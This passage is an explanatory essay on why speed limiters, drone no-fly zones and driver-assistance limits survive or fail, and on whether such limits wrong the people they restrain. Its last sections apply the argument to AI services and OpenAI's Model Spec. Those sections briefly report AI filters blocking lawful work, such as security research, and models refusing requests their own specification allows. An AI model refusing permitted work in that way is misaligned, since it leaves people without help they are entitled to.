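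The limit had inconvenienced professional pilots. A pilot with FAA permission to inspect a runway also needed an unlock from DJI, and could lose a day's work if it was delayed. DJI argued that the operator bears final responsibility for a flight and that regulators now had better tools of their own, including a rule requiring most drones to broadcast their identity and position. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, criticised the change and warned of its effect on pilots who know little about airspace rules.

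Schulman's point is that the block helped some pilots more than others. A professional checks the airspace before a flight and gains little from a drone that can't take off. Someone who got a drone as a birthday present may not know that the airport's airspace extends over the local park. A warning may be enough for that person, who just needs to be told. It won't stop anyone who wants to film a landing plane, but that pilot might have found a way around the old block too.

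DJI dealt with the complaints and paid to process unlocks, while the block mostly protected air passengers who had never heard of it. No law required the block, so DJI was free to remove it once the company no longer thought it worthwhile.

### Electric vans and the 90 km/h limiter

A 1992 European directive made speed limiters compulsory for heavy vehicles, and in 2002 the EU extended the requirement to lighter ones, including vans above 3.5 tonnes. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed to exempt electric vans between 3.5 and 4.25 tonnes from the 90 km/h cap.

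According to the European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), an electric van may carry the same load as a diesel one, but its battery pushes it over 3.5 tonnes and into a category with stricter rules, including a 90 km/h limiter that the diesel van does not have. A summary by the European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), an EU advisory body, says the limiter requirement raises costs for small businesses and slows the switch to electric vans. That switch is behind schedule. Low-emission models made up 8.1% of van sales in 2024, and the Commission put the share needed in 2025 at about 17%.

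In *The Automotive Omnibus proposal and the new vehicle subcategory* (2026), ETSC rejects the exemption, arguing that a heavier vehicle hits harder whatever powers it and that delivery drivers are often under time pressure. In 2018, crashes involving light goods vehicles killed 2,630 people in the EU, 11% of all road deaths. This figure covers vans of every kind, so it doesn't measure the risk from the few that would gain the exemption.

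The two sides are comparing the exempted van with different vehicles. The energy a vehicle brings to a crash is

energy = ½ × mass × speed²

| Fully loaded van | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Electric, 4.25 tonnes, with limiter | 90 km/h | 1.33 megajoules |
| Diesel, 3.5 tonnes, no limiter | 120 km/h | 1.94 megajoules |
| Electric, 4.25 tonnes, exempt | 120 km/h | 2.36 megajoules |

The exempt van carries 78% more kinetic energy than the same van with a limiter, which supports ETSC's objection. It carries 21% more than the diesel van that a business might otherwise buy. If the limiter leads enough buyers to choose diesel, it could even increase the number of vans without one. Requiring limiters on the lighter diesel vans would also end the unequal treatment without letting anyone go faster, but it would impose a new burden on far more businesses.

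The exemption was still a proposal in March 2026, when the EESC adopted its opinion, *Exemption for N2 electric vehicles from speed-limiter requirements* (2026), by 205 votes to one. The committee asked the Commission to make any exemption conditional and to evaluate it after a set period. Its opinion doesn't bind the European Parliament or the national governments, which must agree on the final law.

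### Tesla's speed offset in Europe

Tesla's driver-assistance system steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver watches the road. Tesla used to call it Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and has renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. The dispute is over whether a car that does most of the driving should keep to the speed limit.

The European version has two functions that can take the car over the speed limit. Contextual Max Speed adjusts the car's speed to the traffic around it. Speed Offset lets the driver choose a margin above the limit that the car has detected, originally up to 50%, which allowed 75 km/h on a 50 km/h street. According to the Finnish transport agency Traficom (2026), the car doesn't always use the full margin because it keeps adapting to the situation. On Finnish motorways it can't exceed the 120 km/h maximum.

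Tesla gave Traficom two reasons for the offset. The car sometimes misreads the limit and would otherwise go too slowly, and a car that kept strictly to the limit could disrupt traffic when everyone else was speeding. Thatcham's test gives the first reason some support, since the Tesla was usually wrong by 10 mph when it misread a limit. If the car reads 20 mph where the limit is 30, it needs a 50% offset to reach the real limit. But the offset also applies when the car reads the sign correctly, and a driver can correct an occasional error by pressing the accelerator.

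Tesla offers data for the second reason in *Article 39*, its published case for European approval. It sampled 708 occasions in Europe when the system exceeded the detected limit. In 98% of the high-speed cases, the system drove no faster than the median speed of surrounding traffic. This is fairly good evidence that the system follows traffic and seldom leads it. It doesn't show that following is safe, because a car that matches speeding traffic is also speeding.

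Tesla's broader figures don't settle the matter either. In North America, major collisions were 40% to 69% less frequent with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with active safety features. As Tesla acknowledges, the comparison doesn't control for weather, time of day or traffic density, and drivers choose when to switch the system on. The comparison also covers the whole system, so even a perfect version would not show whether the speed functions make FSD safer or more dangerous.

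#### The Dutch approval

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved the system on 10 April 2026 after testing it for more than 18 months. The approval was provisional and applied only in the Netherlands, but other EU countries could choose to recognise it. RDW said the system contributes positively to road safety if drivers use it correctly, and stressed that the driver remains responsible.

By June, nearly 40,000 Teslas had covered about 24 million km with the system in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents", according to RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. That is only about 600 km per car. Ordinary drivers would cause about 0.12 deaths over the same total distance at a rate of roughly five deaths per billion kilometres, which is typical of a safe European country. The clean record therefore rules out a disaster, but it can't show that the system is safer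 than a human driver. RDW has made Tesla report monthly instead of yearly, so better data should follow.

#### Objections to the speed functions

On 30 April 2026, the Swedish Transport Administration wrote to the EU committee that will decide on approval. Claims Journal reports that it recommended a vote against the system unless Tesla removed its ability to exceed speed limits. The Administration argued that automated cars that routinely break the limit undermine the law and lose some of the safety benefit expected from automation. The Swedish Transport Agency, a separate body, casts Sweden's vote and was still working out its position in June.

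ETSC wrote to the Commission on the same day. In *Ensuring transparent and inclusive EU policy making for assisted driving systems* (2026), it pointed out that the committee meets in private although its vote would affect far more than one company. If the EU authorises a technology that existing rules don't allow, the Commission must then start changing the rules to allow it. Traficom expects this to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use the same technology. An exemption for Tesla could therefore become the standard for the whole industry, and more careful rivals would have to decide whether to let their own systems exceed the speed limit.

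In September, ETSC published a position paper, *The Speed Offset and Contextual Max Speed Functions of Tesla's FSD (Supervised)*, and asked governments to reject both functions. The accompanying press release is titled *Tesla FSD speed offset function breaches UN and EU rules* (2026). Tesla had requested an exemption from the UN rules on driver assistance so that the car could match surrounding traffic. According to Týden.cz's *Spor o Tesla FSD v Evropě sílí* (2026), ETSC complained that Tesla never requested an exemption for the offset. If that is right, governments could refuse the offset without rejecting the rest of the system.

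#### The reply that the driver stays responsible

Supporters of approval replied that the law had not changed. A spokesperson for Denmark's road authority told Reuters that drivers are fully responsible when they use the system, including for keeping to the speed limit. An Estonian official agreed that speeding was a concern but said Estonia had approved the system because the driver is ultimately responsible. Traficom adds that drivers can already speed in any car, including with cruise control.

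This reply addresses who pays the fine, but not how often cars will speed. A driver on cruise control who enters a village has to choose whether to slow down. With a 50% offset, the car detects the new limit and adds the same margin, so a choice made once on a motorway could later set the car's speed to 45 km/h in a 30 km/h zone outside a school. According to ETSC's briefing on the van exemption, a pedestrian is five times as likely to survive a collision at 30 km/h as at 50 km/h. The system may well slow down when it detects children, but the driver's setting no longer requires it to.

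Traficom also expects people to use the offset to speed. Its specialist Jukka Juhola said that speeding is very common in Finland and may be just as common with the system on. In the switching model, the offset reduces the effort of speeding to one menu choice.

#### The cut to 10%

EU-wide approval needs the votes of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population. Germany's vote carries a lot of weight because it has almost a fifth of that population. Its transport minister backed fast approval in October, as Stan (2026) reported in *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*. But Germany set conditions, including a new name and a maximum offset of 10%, according to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *荷兰RDW批准特斯拉欧洲FSD调整* (2026).

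In early November, RDW approved both changes. The offset is now limited to 10% and returns to zero each time the car starts. The other speed-related functions are off by default. *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%* (Afonso, 2026) reports that Tesla requested the changes itself. They match Germany's conditions so closely that Tesla almost certainly made the request because of the coming vote.

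The result closely resembles the EU's rule for ISA. Drivers can still exceed the limit, but they have to choose to do so on every trip. On a 50 km/h street, the offset now allows 55 km/h instead of 75. This is too small to solve the problem Tesla used to justify the feature, since a car that reads 20 mph in a 30 mph zone would reach only 22. Tesla gave up most of the feature anyway, which suggests that access to the European market mattered more to the company than the offset.

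It is still unclear whether the concession is enough. Prior (2026) reported in *Tesla (NASDAQ: TSLA) Sits Three EU Votes Short Of FSD Approval* that, by late November, Italy's support had brought the number of supporting states to 12, three short of the minimum. The vote had slipped from October, and ETSC's *Q&A* (2026) gives 15 December as a possible date. According to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*, the Commission wants further safety changes first. If the states reject the system, the Dutch approval lapses after six months, and the national approvals based on it lapse too.

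Tesla has behaved differently in the United States, where carmakers certify their own vehicles and don't need a regulator's approval before selling them. American drivers can choose among modes that run from "Sloth" to "Mad Max", which reportedly goes as fast as 85 mph. But a company that loosens a limit doesn't always give users more control over it. Tesla also removed the setting for choosing a maximum speed, and Magid, who wanted to keep the car slower, complains about the loss in *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*.

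### Limits that lasted

German carmakers' voluntary cap of 250 km/h is almost forty years old. The usual explanation is that the companies hoped to head off a general speed limit on the autobahn. Porsche never joined, and BMW and Mercedes now raise the cap on some fast models for customers who buy an optional package. The cap has lasted, but it has become less of a safety limit and partly a way to sell upgrades.

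Volvo drivers can't opt out of the company's 180 km/h cap. Volvo sold about 705,000 cars in 2019, the year before the cap, and about 763,000 in 2024. Sales also depend on other factors, such as new electric models, so these figures can't show that the cap did no harm, but they make it unlikely that buyers left in large numbers. Few would have had a reason to, because outside Germany a Volvo driver could own the car for years without reaching the cap. Renault, which introduced its own cap after Volvo, sells mostly small and family cars, whose drivers are even less likely to miss the extra speed.

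Lorry limiters are a more demanding test, because a driver on a clear motorway may run against the 90 km/h cap for hours. The rule has nevertheless lasted since the 1990s, and the EU has extended it to lighter vehicles. Three things probably helped. Every haulier has the same cap, so none loses work to a faster rival. The legal limit for heavy lorries on European motorways is usually 80 or 90 km/h, so the limiter prevents little that drivers were allowed to do. And the buyer is often an employer, who saves fuel and avoids fines without having to endure the tedium of driving at the cap.

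### Limiters for convicted speeders

American politicians rejected universal limits, but some adopted much stricter ones for dangerous drivers. Washington, DC, passed a law in 2024 that provides for speed limiters in these drivers' cars, and Virginia and Washington State followed in 2025. Virginia's law, in force since July 2026, lets courts order a limiter for people convicted of reckless driving at very high speeds. Washington State's law takes effect in 2029.

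These devices physically hold the car to the limit or close to it, a stricter control than California's bill would have imposed on any driver. They met less resistance partly because someone who would otherwise lose their licence may welcome a limiter that lets them get to work. The laws also follow a familiar model, the alcohol interlock, which many states already order for drunk drivers.

Narrow laws that require limiters only for convicted drivers stop the worst speeders from switching the limiter off, as they can with a removable default. But police have to catch a driver and a court has to convict them first, so the limiter is installed only after the offence, and sometimes after a death. A convicted driver may also borrow someone else's car.

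### A stronger European rule by 2030?

The Leader reported in July 2026 that the Commission was examining automatic slowing for new cars, which suggests that Europe's general rule could become stricter too. The Commission has not yet made a proposal, and any proposal would probably have to wait for the 2027 review of the EU's vehicle safety rules.

2030 looks early for a change to the regulation. The Commission proposed the present version in May 2018, and it first applied to new designs a little over four years later, in July 2022. At the same pace, a proposal made at the end of 2027 would take effect in early 2032. The Commission can change some technical details faster by itself, but the driver's right to override the system is in the regulation, so only the Parliament and the national governments can remove it.

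Even if the EU adopts a firmer limit, buyers could avoid it for years by choosing a small electric car or an older design. In the same package as the van exemption, the Commission proposed a new category for electric cars up to 4.2 metres long and said it would try to freeze safety requirements for them for ten years. These cars would still need the current form of ISA, but ETSC warns that they might not need the next one until 2036, and that the category would include popular models such as the Peugeot e-208. Carmakers have also asked that new rules apply only to new designs, which would let them keep selling existing models without a stronger system.

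### What decided whether a limit survived

| Limit | How often people felt it | Whom it mainly protected | Did it bind every maker? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US seat-belt interlock | Every trip | The user | Nearly | Congress banned the requirement within about a year |
| California speed warning | Never in force | Both | Yes, within California | Vetoed |
| US truck limiter | Would have been most of a working day | Mostly others | Yes | Withdrawn before it took effect |
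| DJI no-fly zones | Often for some professionals, rarely for others | Others | No | Replaced by warnings in the US |
| EU limiter on electric vans | On fast roads | Both | Yes, but not diesel rivals | Exemption proposed |
| Limit on Tesla's offset | Whenever a driver wants to speed | Both | Only Tesla offers the function | Tightened from 50% to 10% |
| German 250 km/h cap | Almost never | Both | No | Lasted, with paid exceptions |
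| Volvo and Renault 180 km/h caps | Almost never | Both | No | Lasted so far |
| EU lorry limiter | Most of a working day | Mostly others | Yes | Lasted and grew |
| Limiters for convicted speeders | Every fast trip | Mostly others | Not relevant, since courts impose it | Growing |

How often people notice a limit matters most when a company has set that limit voluntarily. The 180 and 250 km/h caps cost carmakers little because drivers hardly notice them. DJI's blocks got in the way of paying customers, and DJI removed them. This pattern is what the theory would predict, but there are too few voluntary limits to compare for it to count as proof.

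When the law imposes a limit, how often people feel it explains much less about whether it survives. European lorry drivers feel their speed limiter more than American motorists felt the seat-belt interlock, yet only the interlock was repealed. Both rules applied across the market, so competition can't explain the difference. The interlock annoyed tens of millions of voters, many of whom thought that wearing a belt was their own business. The lorry limiter affected a single occupation and protected everybody else on the road. A rule that covers the whole market removes the competitive reason to drop a limit, but it also lets everyone who dislikes the limit oppose the same rule.

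A limit that protects strangers can still fail politically. The American truck rule would have protected them, but opponents stopped it before it took effect. Timing may partly explain the contrast with Europe. Opponents of a proposed limit know what they will lose, while the people it would save don't know that it would save them. Once a limit has been in force for years, companies have paid for it and planned around it, and anyone who wants it removed has to make the case. The van exemption shows how such a case can still succeed. Its supporters point to a competing vehicle that has no limiter, rather than attacking limiters in general.

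Tesla's offset is the only case here in which a company tightened a limit because it wanted something from a regulator. Tesla needed the governments' votes, so it had to persuade them, and they didn't need to prove that the 50% margin had caused crashes. In California and in the American truck dispute, the companies and drivers who opposed a limit could keep things as they were by doing nothing, while its supporters had to win. Who has to act before a product can go on sale may therefore matter as much as any feature of the limit.

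## Surveys and arguments: do limits wrong the people they restrain?

Angry drivers ended the American seat-belt interlock even though it raised belt use. Some people dislike a limit because it is annoying, while others think nobody had the right to impose it. Better design can reduce the annoyance, but it won't satisfy someone who objects on principle. Surveys give some idea of how common each complaint is, but judging whether the principled complaint is justified requires ethical argument.

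### How many drivers would accept speed assistance

*ISA in the USA?* (Reagan and Cicchino, 2024) reports a survey of 1,802 Americans who drove at least once a week. Each person heard about one of three randomly assigned versions of intelligent speed assistance (ISA): a warning, an accelerator that pushes back, or a limiter that stops the car from accelerating further. With every version, drivers could set the speed at which it acted, up to 10 mph over the limit. They could also switch it off for a trip, but it would turn on again the next time they started the car. The table shows the percentage who agreed with each statement.

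| Statement | Warning | Pedal that pushes back | Limiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISA would be acceptable | 64% | 50% | 52% |
| I would keep it on | 61% | 48% | 45% |
| It may come back on at every start | 59% | 51% | 48% |
| I would often override it | Not asked | 46% | 49% |
| All new cars should have it | 66% | 52% | 59% |
| It may act at 1–2 mph over the limit | 33% | 30% | 25% |
| It may act at 5 mph over | 52% | 39% | 34% |
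| It may act at 10 mph over | 79% | 58% | 54% |

Each group had about 600 people, so chance is unlikely to explain a gap of more than six percentage points between groups. The preference for the warning is real, but the wording may have contributed to it, because only the description of the warning included a promise that the system would not record any information about the driver.

The warning's lead in acceptability was no longer statistically significant after Reagan and Cicchino adjusted for people's other answers, including how useful and effective they thought their version was. If people prefer a warning because they find it more useful, adjusting for usefulness removes part of that preference, so the unadjusted figures are probably the better guide.

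Some people who support limiters evidently want them for other drivers more than for themselves. In the limiter group, 59% wanted the system in all new cars, but only 45% would have kept it on themselves, so at least one person in seven wanted everyone to have a limiter without saying they would keep their own on. People in all three groups also thought ISA would help reckless and young drivers more than most other kinds of driver.

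The answers about thresholds suggest that many Americans think the real limit is somewhat higher than the posted one. That leeway matters most on slow roads. A car going 35 mph on a 25 mph street has almost twice the kinetic energy of one going 25 mph.

European surveys also find a good deal of support. According to SWOV, a Dutch road safety institute, 59% of people in a 2004 study of 23 European countries supported ISA. Among the German lorry drivers in the survey that ETSC reported, 16% said they switched ISA off, compared with 56% for lane-keeping. The 16% may understate resistance, because older lorries don't have ISA. If the figure covers all the drivers surveyed and only half had ISA, about a third of those who had it switched it off.

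Although 53% of the lorry drivers found the frequent warnings, errors and interventions distracting or annoying, most considered assistance systems useful. About 32% had received no briefing on the technology in their vehicles, and 45% relied on informal instructions from colleagues. These answers suggest that many drivers objected to how the systems worked rather than to having them.

### Why people might say yes and leave the sound off

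In the American survey, 61% said they would keep a warning on, but only 14% of the cars inspected at dealerships had an audible speed warning switched on. These figures measure different things, so the gap doesn't mean that most of the people who said yes would have changed their minds in a real car.

The survey described a system with gentle warnings, each lasting no more than five seconds and combining a visual signal with either a "noticeable but unobtrusive" sound or a vibrating pedal. A respondent who planned to mute the sound but keep the light could truthfully have agreed to keep the system on. In the inspections, 70% of cars with a speed warning had at least the visual part on, so the survey figure falls between the two observed figures.

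The default settings also differed, because the imagined system came on every time the car started, whereas at least some of the inspected cars had left the factory with the warning off. The owners of those cars may never have looked for it.

Even so, surveys probably overstate how many people would use ISA. It is easy to approve of a safety system in an interview, and few of these people had driven with one. Of the 5,447 people the survey company contacted, 2,532 refused to take part, and they may have had less patience with the subject. About 70% of those who answered said they would want ISA if it lowered their insurance costs. But *The adoption and application of Intelligent Speed Assistance by private motorists* (Day, Norman and colleagues, 2023) cites a trial that had great difficulty finding volunteers even though it offered 30% off their premiums.

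### What British drivers want to be able to refuse

Day and colleagues interviewed 40 British drivers in 2022. Half had cars with an ISA system that could reduce the car's speed, and half did not. The researchers matched the two groups by sex and driving experience. Of the 20 drivers who had the system, six kept it on all the time, 11 used it for particular journeys and three never used it. Forty interviews are too few to establish how common a view is, but they can help explain why people hold it.

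Most drivers in both groups were happy for new cars to have ISA, as long as they could override it and switch it off. Most also opposed making it compulsory to use. Many disliked feeling that a machine was telling them what to do, but only a few of those without ISA objected on principle, including one who thought it would infringe on the "spirit of freedom" of driving. Practical worries were much more common. Drivers wanted to be able to override ISA to overtake, avoid a hazard or correct the system when it misread a sign.

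Many drivers also saw a drawback to having a choice, because they expected the people most likely to speed to be the least likely to use ISA properly. One said it would be "a bit of a useless system" if someone speeding on purpose could override it. Some of those who already had ISA would have preferred a version that was hard or impossible to switch off, though they didn't think the public would accept it. A few suggested a compromise in which the override would work only for a short time, perhaps 30 seconds or a minute.

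Fairness mattered to some drivers too. One was happy with the technology if the rules were "absolutely the same for everyone" but uncomfortable about being the only one with a limited car. In the American survey, people who said they would want ISA if most other cars had it were more likely to say they would keep it on. A mandate may therefore make a limit more acceptable to the people it restrains, as well as stopping carmakers from competing to remove it.

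### The case for leaving the choice to the driver

In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may coerce adults only to prevent harm to others, not for their own good. Someone who drives fast on an empty road at night, with no passengers, can argue that the danger is mostly to themselves. The law generally lets people climb mountains and ride motorcycles despite the risk.

Drivers can also argue that they know more than the authority that sets the speed limit. The authority sets it in advance, for a whole stretch of road and all weathers, while the driver can see current conditions. One of the British drivers described a long, straight country road with no junctions or farm gates, where he felt safe going fast, and said he would never speed through a town. If he is right about the road, the limiter delays him there without protecting anyone.

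A more philosophical objection is that a driver whose car can't speed past a school can't do the right thing by choosing to slow down. Some legal scholars worry that people will get less practice in acting responsibly if machines remove every opportunity to act badly. About a quarter of the British drivers had the related practical fear that ISA would weaken their skills or attention.

The objection extends beyond cars. In *Freedom and Privacy in Ambient Intelligence*, Brey (2006) examined homes and other places full of computers that respond to the people there. Designers often intend such technology to give people more freedom and control, but Brey argues that it can also limit their freedom and autonomy. Steve Gooding of the RAC Foundation made a similar complaint about cars that increasingly control what drivers may do.

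How seriously a limit threatens autonomy depends on how it works. *The Voluntariness of Persuasive Technology* (Smids, 2012) distinguishes coercive technologies, which control people through force or credible threats, from manipulative ones, which influence people in ways they are unaware of and cannot control. A limiter without an override is coercive. The EU's version of ISA is neither, because drivers notice the warning or pedal resistance and can override it. The autonomy argument is therefore much stronger against a hard cap than against the EU's current rule.

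A few of the British drivers opposed fitting ISA because they thought it would eventually lead to compulsory use. Their concern is plausible, since the European Commission is already examining technology that slows speeding cars automatically. But the risk of a later, stricter rule is a weak reason to reject a mild one that works, because if a compulsory limiter would be wrong, people can oppose it when someone proposes it.

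### The harm to other people

Mill's principle does little to justify most speeding, because speeders share the road with pedestrians and others who never agreed to the risk. Even a driver who thinks the road is empty may be wrong. John Locke argues in the *Second Treatise of Government* that people are poor judges of their own cases. His point applies here too, since several of the British drivers thought ISA would suit people less skilled than themselves.

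A speed limiter only stops drivers from doing what the law already forbids. As Zipper put it in an interview with Streetsblog USA (2022), "no one is restricting your ability to drive legally". A driver who thinks a limit is too low has a complaint against the authority that set it, and can ask for a higher one.

*Need for speed?*, a philosophy article, goes further and argues that, with few exceptions, the law should require a limiter that makes speeding impossible. Its argument rests on four conditions for regulating a product's design:

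- The regulation greatly reduces the harm that illegal use does to others, without causing comparable harm.
- The use in question ought to be illegal.
- The regulation leaves every significant lawful use possible.
- No other feasible method would prevent the harm more efficiently.

This is a narrow principle. It wouldn't justify banning alcohol, for instance, because a ban would prevent a great deal of lawful drinking.

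The worry about character also looks weaker when other people's safety is at stake. Bollards stop drivers from mounting the pavement, and few people complain that this takes away a chance to be considerate. A driver with a speed limiter still has to decide whether to tailgate, look at a phone or give a cyclist room.

But a perfect limiter would be stricter than the law is in practice. Police often ignore minor speeding, and legislators may have set some limits with that in mind. Drivers could reasonably ask authorities to review the limits before cars enforce every one exactly.

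### An overtaking emergency

Suppose a car is overtaking a lorry doing 80 km/h on a road with a 100 km/h limit, and must gain 75 metres on it to pass safely. This takes 13.5 seconds at 100 km/h and about 6.8 seconds at 120 km/h. If an oncoming car is doing 100 km/h, the driver needs about 750 metres of clear road at the lower speed and about 410 metres at the higher one.

A driver who knows the car can't exceed 100 should wait for a longer gap before overtaking. But people misjudge gaps, and a hard cap would then stop them from speeding up to finish overtaking, though braking and dropping back would often be safer. This is a good reason to include an override, but not a reason to leave ISA off. Even the 30-second override that one British driver suggested would be long enough to finish overtaking.

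Letting drivers choose when to use ISA reduces its safety benefit. Day and colleagues cite estimates that compulsory intervening ISA on every car could cut serious road injuries by up to 29%, compared with 12% if drivers could use it at their discretion and 3% if it only gave advice. For every 1,000 serious injuries, the compulsory version would therefore prevent up to 170 more than the discretionary one. Being unable to speed in emergencies would have to cause about that many extra injuries to cancel the difference, which seems unlikely. A system that drivers could override briefly but not switch off might keep much of the benefit and still allow for emergencies.

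### A wrongly read sign

One of the British drivers said his car sometimes read signs on the backs of lorries and slowed from 70 mph to 50. The usual reply to the autonomy argument fails in this case because the car was preventing lawful driving, possibly with fast traffic close behind.

A compulsory limiter that made this mistake would violate the condition about lawful use in *Need for speed?*, and perhaps the one about causing comparable harm. In Thatcham's tests, even the best of three cars got about one limit change in ten wrong. Until systems are much more accurate, drivers need an override for the sake of the law as well as their own freedom.

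A car that overestimates the speed limit raises no autonomy problem. If it reads 50 where the limit is 30, it fails to help, but the driver is still responsible for noticing the sign. A maker could therefore let the car intervene firmly only where the camera and the map agree, and give a warning elsewhere.

### Whom an AI limit protects

The same questions apply to AI services, but the answers depend on who would bear the harm. When an adult asks a chatbot for harsh criticism of their own writing, or for help planning a risky solo hike, the risk is mainly theirs. Warning them respects their choice, but their own good is not enough to justify refusing.

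When someone asks for help making a bomb, the risk falls on others, and Mill's principle supports a firm limit. However, an AI filter is more likely than a speed limiter to block lawful activity, because speeding is illegal for nearly everyone, while the same request for attack code may come from a criminal or from one of the security workers who complained about blocked work. Wrongly blocking a request is like a speed limiter misreading a sign. People with a lawful reason can get past the filter through verified access, much as drivers can override a limiter by pressing the pedal, but getting verified access takes days.

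OpenAI uses a similar division in its Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), hard rules, which users and developers cannot override, mostly cover catastrophic risks, direct physical harm, lawbreaking and attempts to undermine the order of authority among instructions. Most other rules are defaults, which OpenAI says is because it values "human autonomy and intellectual freedom".

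Some defaults are easier to change than others. The model may adjust its tone to suit what a user seems to like, but it should give up objectivity only if the user explicitly asks. Requiring an explicit request is an altering rule of the kind Ayres studied. The user needs only one sentence to make the change, and the rule keeps the model from drifting into flattery that nobody chose.

### Human agency in the October 2026 Model Spec

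OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes facilitating human agency as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both the boundaries and the application.

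*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage on paternalism from the new text, which warns that a model that privately decides what someone really wants "undermines human agency by substituting its own judgment". In the passage's example, a user is about to send an angry email. The model may point out that the user could regret it, as a car might give a warning that the driver can override, but it should not treat its own prediction of regret as the user's decision.

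OpenAI still sets some firm limits. The red-line principles in its *Model Spec* (2025) rule out using its models to facilitate critical and high-severity harms, such as acts of violence, and Mowshowitz found these principles unchanged in the new version. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that OpenAI keeps firm limits only where people need protection.

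Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI moved the rule about controlling and communicating side effects from the highest level of authority to a level that users can explicitly override. This may change little in practice, but side effects can harm other people, so Mill's principle supports user control less here than in the case of the angry email.

The Model Spec is evidence of how OpenAI intends its models to behave, but OpenAI acknowledges that they do not yet fully follow it. A model may therefore still refuse a request that the document allows, or give help that it prohibits.

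### Users under 18

The autonomy argument concerns adults, and Mill expressly excluded children. OpenAI's Model Spec accordingly adds safeguards for users under 18 on top of the ordinary rules. Any age-based limit is difficult to apply because it requires knowing who is a child.

Suppose a service estimates age from how people write, and 100 of every 1,000 users are under 18. If it correctly identifies 90% of the minors and mistakes 5% of the adults for minors, it restricts 90 minors and 45 adults, so a third of the people it restricts are adults. The other ten minors get the adult version. These figures are invented, but any service that has to guess users' ages faces a choice between restricting more adults and missing more minors.

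Letting adults prove their age would reduce the unfairness. The limit would then be a default for adults and a hard cap for children. But proof usually means an identity document or a face scan, so adults would have to give up some privacy to lift the limit.

### Limits that protect the company

OpenAI also lists maintaining its "license to operate" among the Model Spec's goals. A company may refuse a request because answering could bring a lawsuit, bad press or trouble with a regulator, even if the answer would harm nobody. Neither the user's good nor the safety of others justifies such a limit.

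The company can reply that it is free to decide what it sells. A bookshop that won't stock a book doesn't wrong its customers, who can buy it elsewhere. This answer is reasonable while good alternatives exist, but it weakens as people come to depend on a few services. OpenAI expects AI to become comparable to basic internet infrastructure, and gives this as a reason to restrict intellectual freedom only when necessary.

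Hidden limits are harder to defend than open refusals. If a chatbot quietly gives a vaguer answer to protect its maker, the user can't object or go elsewhere, which makes the limit manipulative in Smids's sense. OpenAI has committed not to use hidden instructions in ChatGPT to intentionally compromise objectivity, and says it aims to optimise answers for users' benefit rather than for revenue.

Users also have less say over these limits than drivers have over speed limits, because drivers can vote against the people who set them. Constantin reports that OpenAI has asked the public where it disagrees with the new balance, and the company says earlier feedback led to many changes. But OpenAI's own staff approve the final text, and a ChatGPT user who disagrees with it can send feedback or leave.
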